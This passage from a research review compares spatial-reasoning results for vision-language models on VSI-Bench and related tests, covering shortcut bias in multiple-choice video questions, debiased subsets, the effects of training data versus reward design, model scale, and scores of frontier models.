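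| | Original, with video | Original, no video | Debiased, with video | Debiased, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +17.4 | +11.7 |

On the original test, the gain without the video was 92% as large as the gain with it. On the debiased test it was still 67% as large, so the filters removed only some of the shortcuts. These percentages do not directly measure how much of the normal gain comes from shortcuts, because the model may answer from the video when it has one and rely on patterns when it does not. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones.

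Other video tests have this flaw too. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found that models scored above chance without the video on all six benchmarks it examined, by nearly 28 points on EgoSchema. Most of this advantage disappeared when the models saw only the answer options, so the clues came mainly from how the question and options fit together.

*SpatialDuet* (November 2026), a method that chooses between two specialised models for each type of question, scored 64.3% on part of VSI-Bench, 6.9 points above its baseline, Cambrian-S-3B. The lead was about as large on 1,160 debiased questions, so shortcuts do not seem to explain it. The improvement came from combining models rather than from a new reward.

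### Data, scale and reward design

Yang, Zhu and colleagues' 7B model scored 60.6% on VSI-Bench after SFT, compared with 45.6% for SpaceR. They then trained it on written reasoning and used GRPO with conventional rewards for answers, format and 3D boxes, which raised the score to 61.2%. The next table compares the effects of changing the data with those of changing the training method or reward. SpaceEra++ and *Smooth Operator* appear in earlier sections.

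| Change | Effect on VSI-Bench |
|---|---|
| **Data** | |
| SpaceR: adding 91,000 questions about scanned rooms | +19.4 |
| *Visual Spatial Tuning*, 3B: adding spatial video data | +16.6 |
| *Visual Spatial Tuning*, 7B: tripling all the data | +3.6 |
| **Training method or reward** | |
| *Smooth Operator*: full method instead of GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward | +5.6 |
| SpaceEra++: adding two map rewards | +2.9 |
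| SpaceR without maps: reinforcement learning instead of SFT | +2.3 |
| SpaceR: adding the map mechanism | +1.7 |
| *Visual Spatial Tuning*, 7B: adding written reasoning and GRPO after SFT | +0.6 |

On VSI-Bench, adding training data similar to the test affected the score several times as much as most changes to the reward did. The amount of data mattered less. Spatial video made up only 2% of the *Visual Spatial Tuning* examples, but adding it raised the score far more than tripling the whole dataset did. Adding general video data lowered the score by 0.3 points. Because similar questions share answer patterns, the largest gains from data probably come partly from shortcuts, and the table may overstate how much spatial ability the models learned from the data.

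Reward design can matter more on other tests. In *Visual Spatial Tuning*, the reasoning and reinforcement stages raised scores by 5.5 points on 3DSRBench and 2.8 on MMSI-Bench, but lowered the RealWorldQA score by 3.7 points. After training on the written examples but before GRPO, the model scored 31.7% on MMSI-Bench with reasoning and 33.6% without it. GRPO raised the score with reasoning to 35.3%, so reasoning went from hurting performance to helping it slightly.

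SpatialThinker compares its method with plain GRPO using the same data and base model. Plain GRPO added 4.0 points across the twelve tests, and the extra rewards and scene graphs added a further 3.2. This is the best evidence that a richer reward can help outside the training set. However, the comparison uses only one training dataset and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of writing a scene graph.

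Using a larger model helped more on some benchmarks than on others. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues increased model size from 3 to 32 billion parameters, SFT scores rose from 30.2% to 36.0% on MMSI-Bench but only from 57.9% to 58.7% on VSI-Bench. Newer general-purpose models have also caught up with specialised ones. Lee and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-4B at 62.8% on VSI-Bench before any of their spatial training, slightly above the specialised 7B model's 61.2%. Scores also depend on the evaluation, since the same 4B model scored at most 46.8% before training in the Spatial-SSRL experiments.

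Lee and colleagues compared models on their own test using one procedure. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 37.8% of the questions correctly and the specialised *Visual Spatial Tuning* model 36.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 with extended thinking 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking 47.0%. When the models also had to locate the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, Gemini's score fell to 40.6%, GPT-5.2's to 11.5% and Claude's to 4.7%. Those three models date from late 2025, so their scores do not show how well the best systems perform at the end of 2026. Neither does the 36.9% on MMSI-Bench that Yang, Zhu and colleagues list for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.
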